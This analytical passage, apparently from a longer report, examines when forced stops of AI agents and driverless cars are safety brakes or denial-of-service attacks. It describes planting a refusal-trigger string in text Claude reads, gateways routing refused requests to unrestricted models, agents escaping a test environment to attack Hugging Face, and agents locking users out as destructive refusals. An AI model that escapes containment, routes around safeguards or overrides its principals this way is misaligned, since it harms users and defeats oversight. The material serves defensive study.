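$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}),$$

where $d$ measures how far the actual state $s_{t+1}$ is from the baseline state $s'_{t+1}$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

Early experiments in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* tested three baselines on simple learning agents in small grid worlds. In one world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The agent's only task is to walk to a goal, which it can reach equally fast with or without taking the dish off the belt. If the baseline is the starting state, an eaten dish counts as a change, so the agent has a reason to take the dish away. This interference occurred with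 two of the three ways of measuring distance from the baseline. According to *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, the third did not cause it because the agent could never return to the starting state, so the penalty stayed at its maximum whatever the agent did.

A second baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. But in another example, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. In the baseline the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a departure. The agent therefore takes the vase off, collects the reward, and puts it back, which researchers call offsetting.

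The stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step. It penalises the agent only once for saving the vase, so the agent has no reason to put it back. Of the three baselines, this is the one whose default is inherited from the agent's earlier actions.

That is also its weakness. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact when the agent is judged, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. The usual fix is to predict how the world would develop with and without the action, and penalize the difference immediately. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) gives an example where this fails. A car accelerates along a straight road towards a red light with a pedestrian crossing. The agent receives the penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later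 stops. From then on, the car will hit the pedestrian if the agent does nothing, so running the light adds no penalty and braking would probably add a new one.

Some of these problems come from the penalty and would not affect a unanimity-gated agent. Its gate does not reward it for staying close to the default, so it has no reason to take the sushi or put back the vase. The car problem could still affect it. If one model expects the light to turn green in time, the models will disagree about braking, and the agent will keep rolling if that is the default.

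Whether an agent should undo its own work depends on what the work was for. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it, while an agent that saves a vase should not put it back in danger. Vika suggests using the never-acted baseline, which allows undoing, and rewarding every state in which the task remains done, so that the agent keeps the vase safe. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent undoing may also outweigh the penalty for harmful side effects. They add that many tasks have no clear end state, and that an agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes has a reason to avoid being switched off.

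Vika also suggests restarting the never-acted baseline whenever the agent earns a reward. *Low impact agency* considers a similar compromise, in which the baseline covers a limited window of time. The agent can then close the door it has just opened, but has no reason to reverse something it did years ago. Such a reversal could do severe harm if people have since made plans around the original action.

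An agent can also manipulate what the baseline measures. In a comment on Vika's post, Stuart Armstrong argues that the stepwise penalty is time-inconsistent, meaning the agent would give something up to restrict its own later choices. Some penalties depend on how much an action changes what the agent could achieve. The agent can reduce such a penalty by temporarily blocking one of its own moves, even one it would never have made, because the block changes what it could have achieved. As with the standing order for the coin bet, the agent gives something up to change a future comparison.

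The stepwise baseline is still in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it because it penalizes each action only once and does not penalize inaction. But several works from 2026 use a baseline that comes from outside the agent. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, assume a designated baseline action for every state, such as deferring to a person. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) compares actions with a null action that a contract can specify. It counts a change only if it affects a listed system, such as a ledger or database, and the agent cannot reverse it quickly and cheaply. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) discusses Kosoy's proposal to use the expected performance of an agent that always delegates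 to a human as the baseline.

The user's authorisation can also serve as the reference. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) ran 11 frontier models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorised side effects in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal. Ambiguous instructions explain some of these, but the rate was still 8.4% on tasks that contained traps without any ambiguity. The benchmark measures how careless agents are about a reference that someone else has set, but doesn't test whether they would try to change it.

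### Resets, expiry dates and outside defaults

If the agent returns to the same default every period, it has no incentive to guard the status quo. Dziuda and Loeper prove that their players then vote for whatever they prefer today. They also prove that if someone picks the best default for each state of the world, the players do at least as well in total as they would with an inherited default.

An inherited default can do better than a single default that has to serve in all conditions. This happens when conditions change rarely and the players mostly agree, because they will usually have settled on a suitable policy, and it stays in place. The advantage is small in the 2011 draft's example, but it could be larger for a machine that is difficult or impossible to reset. The reservoir agent can close a canal overnight, but it cannot put back the water that has flowed out. Each reset also requires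 new unanimous approval, which gives an attacker another chance to freeze the agent with a corrupted model or a confusing report.

Expiry dates are more flexible because each decision can have its own. If the agent can approve "open today, close tomorrow" as one plan, the plan becomes the default and the canal closes without another vote. The order for the coin bet can run until the bet is settled. The agent then gains 1 from the canal and 0.5 from the bet, which neither a nightly reset nor a simple inherited default achieves. An extension in the 2010 draft suggests that expiry dates are most useful for short-lived opportunities, since players rely on them more when they know current conditions are about to change.

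But a proposer may not want to include an expiry date. Suppose the open canal would lose only 0.5 tomorrow under the dry model and still gain 3 under the wet one. Leaving it open on both days is worth 0.5 under the dry model and 4 under the wet one, while closing it after one day is worth 1 under both. Each version passes the default gate, so a proposer who wants the canal open permanently leaves out the date. The 2010 draft describes the same behaviour in legislators, who attach a sunset clause only when they need it to win the other side's vote. Under the best-option gate, offering both versions freezes the agent, because closing the canal after one day is better under the dry model and leaving it open is better under the wet one.

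An expiry date also needs a fallback, and a bad fallback gives proposers the power that Oregon's school boards had over voters. For example, if the pump contract lapses during a storm, the supplier can demand more to renew it.

The third remedy is to let someone other than the agent set the default. The agent cannot then obtain a standing order or leave itself stuck with yesterday's choice, but whoever sets the default can steer the agent by changing which action counts as the default. A rule that ties the default to conditions would limit their discretion. The 2011 draft gives the example of pensions and unemployment benefits that rise with inflation. A reservoir's default release could similarly rise with the river, although anyone who could falsify the river gauge's readings would control the default as well as the evidence.

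Designers might also make some changes easier than others, for example by letting a few models stop an action but requiring all of them to restart it. Dziuda and Loeper found that such a rule can backfire. Players who would lose from a long stop become less willing to vote for a short one, and the policy the rule favours may be in force less often than under a rule that makes both changes equally hard. The problem disappears if a single vote is enough to stop, because the player who most wants to stop then controls both decisions and doesn't need to guard against how the others might vote later. In an agent, that would let one corrupted model stop an action already under way as well as block a new one.

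## Recorded cases of systems made to stop

The chatbots, coding agents and driverless cars in this section each have a cautious fallback, such as ending the conversation or stopping the car. A single alarm can trigger it, much as one model's veto can freeze the reservoir agent, although none of these systems needs unanimous agreement among models before it acts. The cases show what happens when something outside the system sets off the alarm, and how hard it can be to restart the system afterward.

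### The test string that stopped Claude

Anthropic runs classifiers that check its Claude models' replies and cut a reply off partway if it may violate the company's policies. Applications built on Claude must then handle a partial reply, and at first they received no explanation for it. As Frichette explains in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, Anthropic published a test string, a fixed sequence of characters that reliably triggered a refusal, so that developers could test this without writing a request for something forbidden.

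However, Claude also reads text that the developers didn't write, including web pages, retrieved documents, error logs and other people's messages in a shared chat. Anyone who could put the string in such text could make Claude stop.

Some site owners used the string to keep Claude away. Aphyr, a blogger who was getting a lot of spam from language models, added it to every page of the blog. When Aphyr asked Claude about one of the pages, the chat app paused the conversation and displayed a notice that its safety filters had flagged the chat. Aphyr expected the change to take a few days to take full effect, because Claude often reads a stored copy of a page instead of fetching it again. The string also affected ordinary readers who asked Claude for a summary, while a spammer could switch to another company's model. Aphyr wrote about this just after adding the string, so the post doesn't show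 whether the spam decreased.

One of Aphyr's readers asked whether the string would also stop Claude from working on a code repository, and Aphyr thought it would. Frichette put the string in a file, and Claude stopped as soon as it read the file. An attacker could use this to halt any process that waits for Claude's output, such as code review or the sorting of support tickets. A user could also stop a compliance bot from checking their own messages. That refusal is not cautious if the application lets unchecked messages through, because the user can then escape the rules by triggering a safety feature.

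Frichette also lists a use of the string in malware, presumably to stop analysts from using Claude to take the program apart.

Claude could keep refusing after the message that caused the first refusal. Chat applications commonly store a conversation and send all of it to the model again with each new message. If the string was in the third message, Claude received it again with the fourth and the fifth, and refused each time. The refusals ended only when the application removed or rewrote the message with the string, or cleared the conversation. If nobody had programmed it to do so, the feature stayed down until an operator stepped in. If a unanimity-gated agent had used Claude as one of its judges and shown it the full log of past reports before each decision, one line with the string planted in that log would have blocked every later decision.

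Frichette considers this a risk in how developers connect Claude to untrusted text, not a vulnerability in Claude itself. Developers could filter out the string, keep less history and reset the conversation after a refusal, but each had to do this separately, while Anthropic could fix the problem for everyone. According to Frichette, Anthropic had done so by May 2026, and the string no longer triggers a refusal. The current version of Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals* contains no test string.

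This removed the easy trigger, but Anthropic still warns developers that refusals will continue until the developer resets the conversation. An outsider may also be able to trigger a real classifier with text that resembles a forbidden request, as Zhang, Xiong and Mao did with a different company's filter. Anthropic now recommends retrying a refused request on another Claude model, because the same model will usually refuse again.

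A stop of this kind is also easy to overlook, because Anthropic's system returns a refusal as a successful response, and a monitor that counts only errors will miss it. Batch results likewise list refused requests among those that succeeded.

### Driverless cars that would not move

In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) studied how outsiders could exploit the caution of driverless cars. They examined the software that makes high-level decisions, such as when to stop or change lanes. Because a single fatal crash can badly damage a business, they expected companies to err towards caution. They called the resulting weaknesses semantic denial-of-service vulnerabilities. The program keeps running normally, but the car drives so cautiously that it may never reach its destination.

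The attacker can only leave ordinary objects near the road, walk beside it or drive another vehicle, and cannot tamper with the car's software or sensors. Blocking the road doesn't count as an attack, because a car that stops for a real obstacle is behaving correctly.

Wan and colleagues therefore needed a way to tell excessive caution from justified caution. They wrote rules, called planning invariants, describing situations that should not change the car's decision. For example, a car should keep following its lane if the only objects nearby are stationary and off the road. They then built PlanFuzz, a program that generates situations satisfying these rules and searches for one that changes the decision anyway. PlanFuzz also measures how close each situation comes to changing the decision, because the decision itself stays the same until it suddenly flips and so gives the search little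 guidance.

They tested three planners from two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware, and found nine vulnerabilities. Seven could stop the car permanently, one could keep it from reaching its destination in another way, and one could cause an emergency stop. Wan and colleagues tried three of the nine in a driving simulator with the complete system running:

| What the attacker does | How the planner misjudges it | What the car does |
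|---|---|---|
| Leaves cardboard boxes beside the lane | Finds no path with enough clearance | Stops on a clear road |
| Parks bicycles near a four-way stop | Counts them as traffic that arrived first | Waits at an empty junction |
| Drives close behind the car | Counts the follower as occupying the next lane | Gives up a lane change it needs |

The boxes stopped the simulated car because Autoware's planner required 1.2 metres of clearance on each side. Including the car's width, it needed a gap of about 4.35 metres, while an urban lane can be as narrow as 2.7 metres. The car was still stationary after 30 minutes, and nothing in the code would have made it move again. Wan and colleagues also drove a real car by hand between a box and a rubbish bin in a car park, then ran Autoware's planner on the sensor recordings. The planner output a stop decision in every frame.

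One of the nine vulnerabilities was probably a programming error, which a patch could fix. The other eight came from overcautious settings or rules, and relaxing those could cause collisions. Wan and colleagues suggest a safety margin that shrinks as the car slows, or a detector for suspicious arrangements of objects, but they tested neither.

They also measured how quickly PlanFuzz could find the vulnerabilities again. When started from scenarios known to lead to a vulnerability, PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average, while a general-purpose testing tool found none in 24 hours. This supports the earlier point that someone with a copy of an agent can search for inputs that freeze it, although PlanFuzz needs access to the source code. The tests covered open-source software as it was in 2022, so they are only indirect evidence about commercial robotaxis today.

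Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo robotaxi that stopped in the middle of a public road because of traffic cones that weren't blocking its way. Other drivers had to pass it in the oncoming lane. The car called for remote help twice, but the help made things worse. A road crew then came in person, and the trip took over ten minutes longer than it should have. The car's display showed its surroundings correctly, so Wan and colleagues suspect the planner was at fault, but Waymo published no explanation.

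In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco who opposed robotaxis placed traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise cars to stop them. Each car stayed where it was until somebody took the cone off. In the meantime, the companies could not use the cars, and other drivers had to get around them.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stalled at junctions and held up traffic. Waymo suspended its service until the next day. The company said its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote staff a request for confirmation before they proceed. There were so many requests at once that some cars had to wait for an answer. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could act more decisively.

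Nobody was attacking the cars that day, but an attacker could exploit the same weakness. Remote staff can rescue one confused car, but if the same event confuses hundreds, they all wait for the same few people. An operator who runs gated agents at many reservoirs and sends every disagreement to a person would have the same problem, because one confusing forecast could freeze them all at once.

### Refusals during a cyberattack

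In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, tried to investigate an attack on its systems, but evidence of the attack triggered refusals. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an autonomous AI system had used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's servers, stolen credentials, and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend.

Hugging Face first tried to use leading commercial models to reconstruct an attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and exploit code. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on the company's own servers. The analysis, which would usually take days, took hours. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials in the log within the company.

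The refusals hindered Hugging Face and may also have affected customers waiting to learn whether the intruder had reached their data. The team resumed the investigation by switching to another model, so the providers did not have to lift the block. Hugging Face doesn't report how much time it lost or that the refusals led to further damage. The case is therefore good evidence that safeguards can block an investigation, but not that the block made this attack worse.

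At the time, Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the attack, and remarked that the attacker was bound by no usage policy. The attacker turned out to be a set of agents that OpenAI was testing. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents broke out of an isolated test environment while trying to solve cybersecurity problems. They ran mainly on an internal research model, and OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure what its models could do. OpenAI concludes that the safeguards in its products would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe. Other safeguards stopped Hugging Face from studying the attack.

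Nothing in either company's account suggests that the agents were trying to cause refusals, and ordinary traces of an attack were enough to cause them. An intruder who expected the victim to use a commercial model could deliberately add more such material to the logs. *Sorry, I can't help with that*, a newsletter from the security research group Cisco Talos, warns that an adversary might derail an investigation this way, by accident or on purpose. The closest recorded example of a deliberate attempt is the malware that contained Claude's test string.

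Cisco Talos' *The Safety Penalty*, published in August 2026, uses the Hugging Face incident to argue that each organisation should control the safeguards on its own models, because refusals delay defenders while attackers choose models that don't refuse. The argument is strongest if freely available models are nearly as good as commercial ones. Talos believes they have closed most of the gap in reasoning, but the article presents no measurements. Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson, advising defenders to have a capable model ready on their own servers before an incident. It added that this was no argument against safeguards on commercial models.

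Hugging Face could switch quickly because hosting such models is its business. For organisations without the necessary hardware and staff, Talos suggests renting servers to run a model of their choice, or sharing one with others in the same industry. Talos also proposes a gateway that detects refusals and sends the blocked requests to a smaller, unrestricted model. This would have kept the Hugging Face investigation going, but it also removes the veto for everyone who uses the gateway, including an intruder who has taken over an analyst's account.

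The providers have kept their safeguards but made the stops less complete. By default, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 models pass a blocked request to a less capable model, which has its own safeguards and may also refuse. If the user returns to Fable while the original request is still in the conversation, the safeguards may trigger again, for the same reason that the test string kept stopping Claude.

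This still leaves the problem Hugging Face identified, that the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. If both send the same commands, a classifier that receives only the text must either block both or help both. To tell them apart, it needs information about who is asking.

Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore set up programmes for defenders. People whose legitimate defensive work is affected by the safeguards on Anthropic's Opus models can apply to its Cyber Verification Program. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, added a higher tier in August with a more advanced model that is less likely to refuse risky tasks, as Moon reported in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* (2026).

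These programmes help most if defenders join before they need them, since an organisation that applies during an attack may have to wait for approval while the intruder keeps working. Attackers also have a reason to steal verified access. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reports that a breach at the coding tool OpenCode may have exposed the AI provider keys of 1.4% of its Console users. If a provider relaxes its safeguards for every request sent with a verified customer's key, anyone who steals the key gets the relaxed safeguards too.

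## When a forced freeze is a safety brake and when it is an attack

In August 2017, attackers shut down a petrochemical refinery in Saudi Arabia, apparently by accident. They used malware called TRITON to try to reprogram the refinery's safety controllers, the computers that halt the plant when conditions become dangerous (*Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study*, 2022). The controllers compare the code on their redundant processors. According to a report by the security firm FireEye, quoted in CircleID (2017), the code failed this check during the attack and the controllers stopped the plant. The owner investigated the shutdown and found the malware.

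The refinery stopped because parallel units disagreed, which is much the same reason a unanimity-gated agent freezes. Attackers caused that freeze, yet it protected the plant, and a well-meaning person can cause one that hurts people. Whether a forced freeze is a safety brake or a denial of service therefore depends on who can trigger it, whether the default is safe at that moment, how much harm the outage does, and how the agent resumes. The mechanism and the intentions behind it are not enough to decide.

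### One signal for harmful and legitimate agents

*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025) tested whether a website could halt harmful AI agents, such as those trying to collect personal data or spread misinformation, by placing text on its pages for them to read. It then tested the same texts on an agent working on 250 legitimate tasks. The table gives the results for agents running on GPT-5.2.

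| Text on the page | Harmful runs halted at once | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 78.7% |
| Direct order to stop | 52.9% | 0.8% |
| Legal warning | 31.9% | 1.6% |
| Learned text suggesting that the task is illegitimate | 50.0% | 22.0% |
| Machine-optimised string of characters | 6.1% | 48.4% |

The texts that halted the most harmful runs also badly disrupted legitimate work. The learned text did best overall, but it still eliminated almost three quarters of the legitimate agent's successes. The figures come from single runs, and the experimenters made sure that agents encountered the text, which a real website can't do.

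A malicious operator can also weaken the brake by instructing the agent to ignore such signals. With that instruction, the learned text halted 31% of a harmful Grok-4.3 agent's runs instead of 71%. Legitimate operators have less reason to do this, so their agents are more likely to stop.

### When a freeze is worth its cost

Suppose that stopping a harmful act prevents 1,000 units of harm and that every outage causes 20, whether or not the alarm was right. If the act is harmful with probability $p$, a freeze reduces expected harm when $1{,}000p > 20$, or $p > 0.02$. With these figures, an agent should stop even for an alarm that has a 97% chance of being false.

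Now suppose the agent receives one honest alarm a month, which is right half the time. Obeying it gains 480 on average, since half of 1,000 is 500, minus the 20 lost to the outage. Attackers also send alarms when nothing is wrong, and the agent can't tell these from honest ones. Obeying each hostile alarm loses 20, so the trigger is worth obeying if there are fewer than 24 of them a month, and it breaks even at 24.

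More generally, let $a$ be the number of honest alarms a month, $q$ the share that are right, $S$ the saving from stopping a harmful act, and $c$ the cost of an ordinary outage. If attackers send $h$ alarms a month and each causes an outage costing $k$, the trigger is worth obeying when

$$a(qS - c) > hk.$$

Attackers can choose when to strike. If they wait until an outage would cause 500 in losses, one hostile alarm a month turns the gain of 480 into a net loss of 20.

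| Hostile alarms a month | Cost of each hostile outage | Share of all alarms that are false | Net gain a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 50% | 480 |
| 10 | 20 | 95% | 280 |
| 24 | 20 | 98% | 0 |
| 1 | 500 | 75% | -20 |

The average false-alarm rate is therefore misleading. In the second row the operator should keep a trigger that is wrong 95% of the time, while in the last row the operator has reason to disconnect one that is wrong only 75% of the time. A trial during quiet weeks wouldn't reveal this difference, because the operator would measure a loss of 20 from every outage.

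The operator could instead ignore alarms only when an outage would be expensive. If an outage costs 500, freezing is worthwhile only if the probability that the act is harmful is above 0.5. But anyone planning a harmful act could then wait until an outage would be expensive, knowing that the operator would ignore the alarm.

Each model in a unanimity-gated agent accounts for the consequences of staying with the default, but the gate doesn't adjust for the chance that an attacker caused a veto. The designer has to allow for that chance when deciding who can influence the models and what the agent does while frozen.

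### Where the conditions fail

Almost anyone could trigger the emergency brake on Polish trains in 2023. The railway uses a radio signal to halt trains remotely, and Reuters (2023) reported that unauthorised signals stopped 25 trains in four regions on 29 August. *Remotely Stopping Polish Trains* (Schneier, 2023) quotes the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik, who said that the equipment was cheap and that people had discussed the signal online for years.

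The other conditions limited the damage. The head of the company that runs the tracks told Radio Kraków that these stops don't create danger. The dispatcher and the driver check at once whether the signal was genuine, and if it wasn't, the train continues within minutes.

Restricting who can trigger a freeze could also block a needed one, because the first person to notice a danger may have no special authority. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man who became trapped at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button, and he died ten days later. Anyone was allowed to press the button, and fewer people could have helped if only staff had been allowed to.

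Someone with legitimate access can misuse a forced freeze. Zubrzycka-Wasil's *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland* describes trains that would not run after a company other than the manufacturer had serviced them. Hackers hired by that company found software that could immobilise a train after it had spent more than ten days at a rival's repair site. They suspected the manufacturer, which had lost the servicing contract. If they were right, a password on the trigger would have made no difference, because the manufacturer wrote the software.

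Stopping by default can also be unsafe. On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis froze in Wuhan, some of them on overpasses and elevated roads, and trapped passengers for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). Wang (2026) reported in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that nobody was known to be hurt, though videos showed other vehicles hitting stopped cars from behind. Perez explains that an abrupt stop in a chemical plant can cause the release it was meant to prevent. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems "in a safe state", but Perez points out that it doesn't specify what counts as one.

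The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 stalled Waymo's cars and also made it more harmful for them to be in the way. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) recounts that city officials were asking residents to keep off the streets so that emergency crews could get through. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could become obstacles in an earthquake, flood or fire. Freezes can therefore happen when they do the most harm, even if no attacker chooses the time.

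Resuming was difficult too. Stanford CIS noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets could require moving particular cars first. That is hard if the operator treats each car as a separate problem. Laws on stopping AI systems mostly neglect how to restart them. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found binding requirements for stopping in only seven, none of which fully explained when a system may start again.

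### Voting in industrial shutdown systems

Engineers who design shutdown systems for industrial plants have long had to weigh false alarms against missed ones. They often install several sensors and specify how many must vote for a shutdown before the plant stops. Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018) compares the common arrangements:

| Votes needed to stop the plant | Chance of missing a real danger | False shutdowns, relative to one sensor |
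|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 3.3% | 1 |
| 1 of 2 | 0.14% | 2 |
| 2 of 2 | 6.6% | about 1/1,550 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.43% | about 1/520 |

When either of two sensors can shut down a plant, the system rarely misses a danger but has twice as many false shutdowns as it would with one sensor. Requiring both to agree nearly eliminates false shutdowns but doubles the single-sensor chance of missing a danger. Requiring two out of three to agree keeps both errors rare, and Kenexis describes this arrangement as popular where a plant needs high safety but can't tolerate frequent false shutdowns. An agent that acts only when all seven of its models agree is a one-of-seven system, since any model can stop it. If its models raise false alarms independently and equally often, it has seven times as many false stops as an agent with one model.

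The impressive figures for two out of three depend on the sensors failing independently. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, gives the rate of false shutdowns for this arrangement as

$$6(1-\beta)^2\lambda^2 T + \beta\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the rate for one sensor, $T$ is the average repair time, and $\beta$ is the share of failures that affect all the sensors at once. Kenexis' figures match this formula with $\beta$ at zero and a repair time of about 72 hours, if the rates are per hour. If only 5% of failures are shared, the rate of false shutdowns rises from about 1/520 of the single-sensor rate to about 1/19.

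If an attacker can send the same false signal to every sensor, all the models fail together and voting gives no protection, as with the reservoir models that all read one river gauge.

Ye also explains how false shutdowns can make a plant less safe. Operators lose trust in the system and may bypass it, and every restart is another chance for human error. An attacker could send false alarms until the operator disconnects the brake, then do what the brake would have prevented.

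The industry's standard, IEC 61511, requires engineers to specify the maximum acceptable rate of false shutdowns for each safety function, though Ye says they often neglect this. For a system that may face attackers, the designer should also specify how much an outage could cost at the worst time, because a limit on the rate alone would count the attack costing 500 as just one more false shutdown.

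### Making a forced freeze less costly

A designer can authenticate the trigger, so the agent obeys only alarms from approved people or devices. Lee, Kim and Park regard their web texts as a stopgap until websites have an authenticated channel for giving agents instructions. Authentication keeps out strangers, but an approved sender can still pass on a fake alarm. In the attack on request filters that Zhang and colleagues studied, the harmful text could sit in the user's own configuration files, which they suggest inspecting by hand.

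The designer also has to decide what the agent does when it loses the authenticated channel to its supervisors. Industrial shutdown circuits typically stop the plant if they lose power. If the agent likewise stops, anyone who can jam the channel can freeze it without a password. If it keeps running, an attacker can jam the channel to prevent supervisors from stopping it.

One compromise is to let anyone trigger a short pause but let only authenticated people extend it, as the Polish railway stops a train first and then checks the signal. Suppose an unconfirmed pause causes a tenth of the loss of a full outage. A hostile alarm at the worst moment then causes a loss of 50 instead of 500, and the trigger is worth obeying if there are at most nine such alarms a month.

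A time limit has to come with a check like this. If the agent resumes after an hour just because nobody has answered, an alarm not caused by an attacker is still right half the time. Resuming then carries an expected loss of 500, usually far more than the loss from the outage it avoids. Silence is a good reason to resume only if a real danger would have produced an answer by then. An attacker who can delay the answer can also make the agent resume too soon.

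Partial freezes block the suspicious action and let other work continue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching the intervention to the severity of the problem, from slowing or pausing an agent to isolating it or shutting it down. It also makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for reversing the agent's effects when necessary, since stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. Lee, Kim and Park suggest placing their stop signals only on pages where agents can do the most harm, such as payment pages.

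A partial freeze works only if the operator can separate the dangerous part from the rest. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models. As Perez recounts, Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A partial freeze can also let a harmful agent continue by another route, so the designer needs to know which routes remain open.

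If standing still is dangerous, the agent can carry out a safe manoeuvre instead. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. Similarly, a reservoir agent could switch to a release schedule that is acceptable in both wet and dry weather. But if the alarm suggests that the agent is compromised, it would be safer for a simpler, separate controller to carry out the manoeuvre, provided the attacker can't reach that controller too.

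Referring the decision to people makes sense when they know something the agent doesn't, but too many requests at once can overwhelm them, as happened to Waymo's remote staff during the power cut. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended its service sooner.

This weakness doesn't show up in average workloads. Suppose ten people can each answer 12 requests an hour, and a fleet normally sends 60 an hour in total, so they are busy half the time. If an attacker causes 600 extra requests at once, the normal ones keep arriving, so the staff can clear only 60 of the extra requests an hour and need ten hours to catch up. It would help to answer requests about the most serious outages first, and to give the agents a safe manoeuvre to carry out while they wait.

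The system also has to record a forced stop accurately, because a refusal can look like a success, as it could with Claude. When a document makes an automated audit end early, Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* recommends marking the audit incomplete and trying another method. It also recommends keeping the cases in a batch separate so that one refusal can't stop the others.

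### Refusals that harm the user

Some AI agents do more than stop when they suspect wrongdoing. In *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively*, LessWrong contributor hadad (2026) objects to agents that lock people out of their systems or leave notes to prevent other agents from finishing the task. hadad argues that an agent should simply stop and explain that it can't continue, and leave any decision to ban the user or contact the authorities to the company providing the agent.

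The security argument is that an attacker can trigger whatever action the agent takes against suspected wrongdoers by making an innocent user look guilty, for example by planting a file or sending a carefully written email. In the post's hypothetical example, an agent doing routine maintenance at a hospital mistakes the work for a cyberattack and locks the medical records while doctors perform critical procedures. Persuading the agent to reverse the decision could be hard, because developers train models to resist arguments that someone trying to get around the safeguards might also use.

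In the earlier calculation's terms, a lockout could raise the harm from an outage from 20 to 500. If the alarm is right half the time, the lockout must prevent 960 more in harm than an ordinary refusal would to justify the extra 480. The post argues that it would prevent little, because criminals can run an agent on an isolated machine where it can't lock them out of anything. The burden would then fall almost entirely on legitimate users. Lee, Kim and Park's experiment gives this some support, since harmful agents were less likely to stop when their operators had prepared them for the signal.

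Another concern in the post is that an agent that learns during training to sabotage its user when it judges this justified may do the same in situations its designers never considered. This is plausible, but the post includes no experiments that test it. Its main evidence that destructive refusals happen is one account of an AI system that locked someone out of a company's AI system for more than 24 hours, so it is unclear how common such refusals are.

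Stopping can also cause harm, which weakens the argument. The robotaxis in Wuhan trapped their passengers just by stopping. An agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records could leave doctors without them, as a lockout would. A better test is whether stopping leaves people about as well off as if the agent had never started. To pass, the agent may have to finish a step or restore the old records before it stops.

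A fallback can fail this test even if it keeps the service running. As described in the post, an attacker can deliberately trigger a safeguard that responds to suspicious messages by switching to a weaker model. The weaker model then handles the attacker's message and may be easier to manipulate, so the attacker can use the safeguard to steer the system instead of freezing it.

### How much doubt should stop a powerful agent

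Some people think any doubt should be enough to stop a sufficiently powerful agent. The same calculation supports them if the harmful act would cost 1,000,000 instead of 1,000. A freeze that costs 20 is then worthwhile when the probability of harm is above 0.00002. Even if each hostile outage costs 500, obeying the trigger is worthwhile with almost 1,000 hostile alarms a month. If the harm would also be irreversible, the operator can't learn from a mistake and stop the agent next time.

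Perez's study of recorded incidents suggests that failure to stop AI systems is a serious problem. Nothing stopped the system in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents. But the incidents came from a database of harm involving AI, which is less likely to include cases where a system stopped in time. The study is therefore good evidence that people often fail to stop harmful systems, but we can learn little from it about how often they stop harmless ones.

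The opposing view is that stopping can also hurt people, including people it doesn't protect. Someone who presses an escalator's stop button for no reason can injure the riders. The more powerful an agent is, the more people are likely to depend on it, so the harm from an outage may grow along with the harm the agent could do. If a harmful act would do 1,000,000 units of harm and an outage would do 100,000, freezing does less expected harm only when the probability of the harmful act is above 0.1. An agent that stopped at any doubt would then often do more harm than good, and an attacker could cause that harm just by creating doubt.

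Perez describes a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that an ordinary utility function can't express the rule that an agent must never disobey a shutdown command, because the penalty for disobeying would have to be infinitely larger than any reward. The designer has to rank obedience above every other goal instead, so the agent gives no weight to the harm an outage causes, however large.

That ranking is easier to defend for a command from an authorised person than for a veto by one model, because a gauge reading or a planted document can cause a veto. The designer could make the agent always obey the command, and decide separately how readily doubt alone should stop it. Under that ranking the agent doesn't consider the outage, so whoever gives the command has to.

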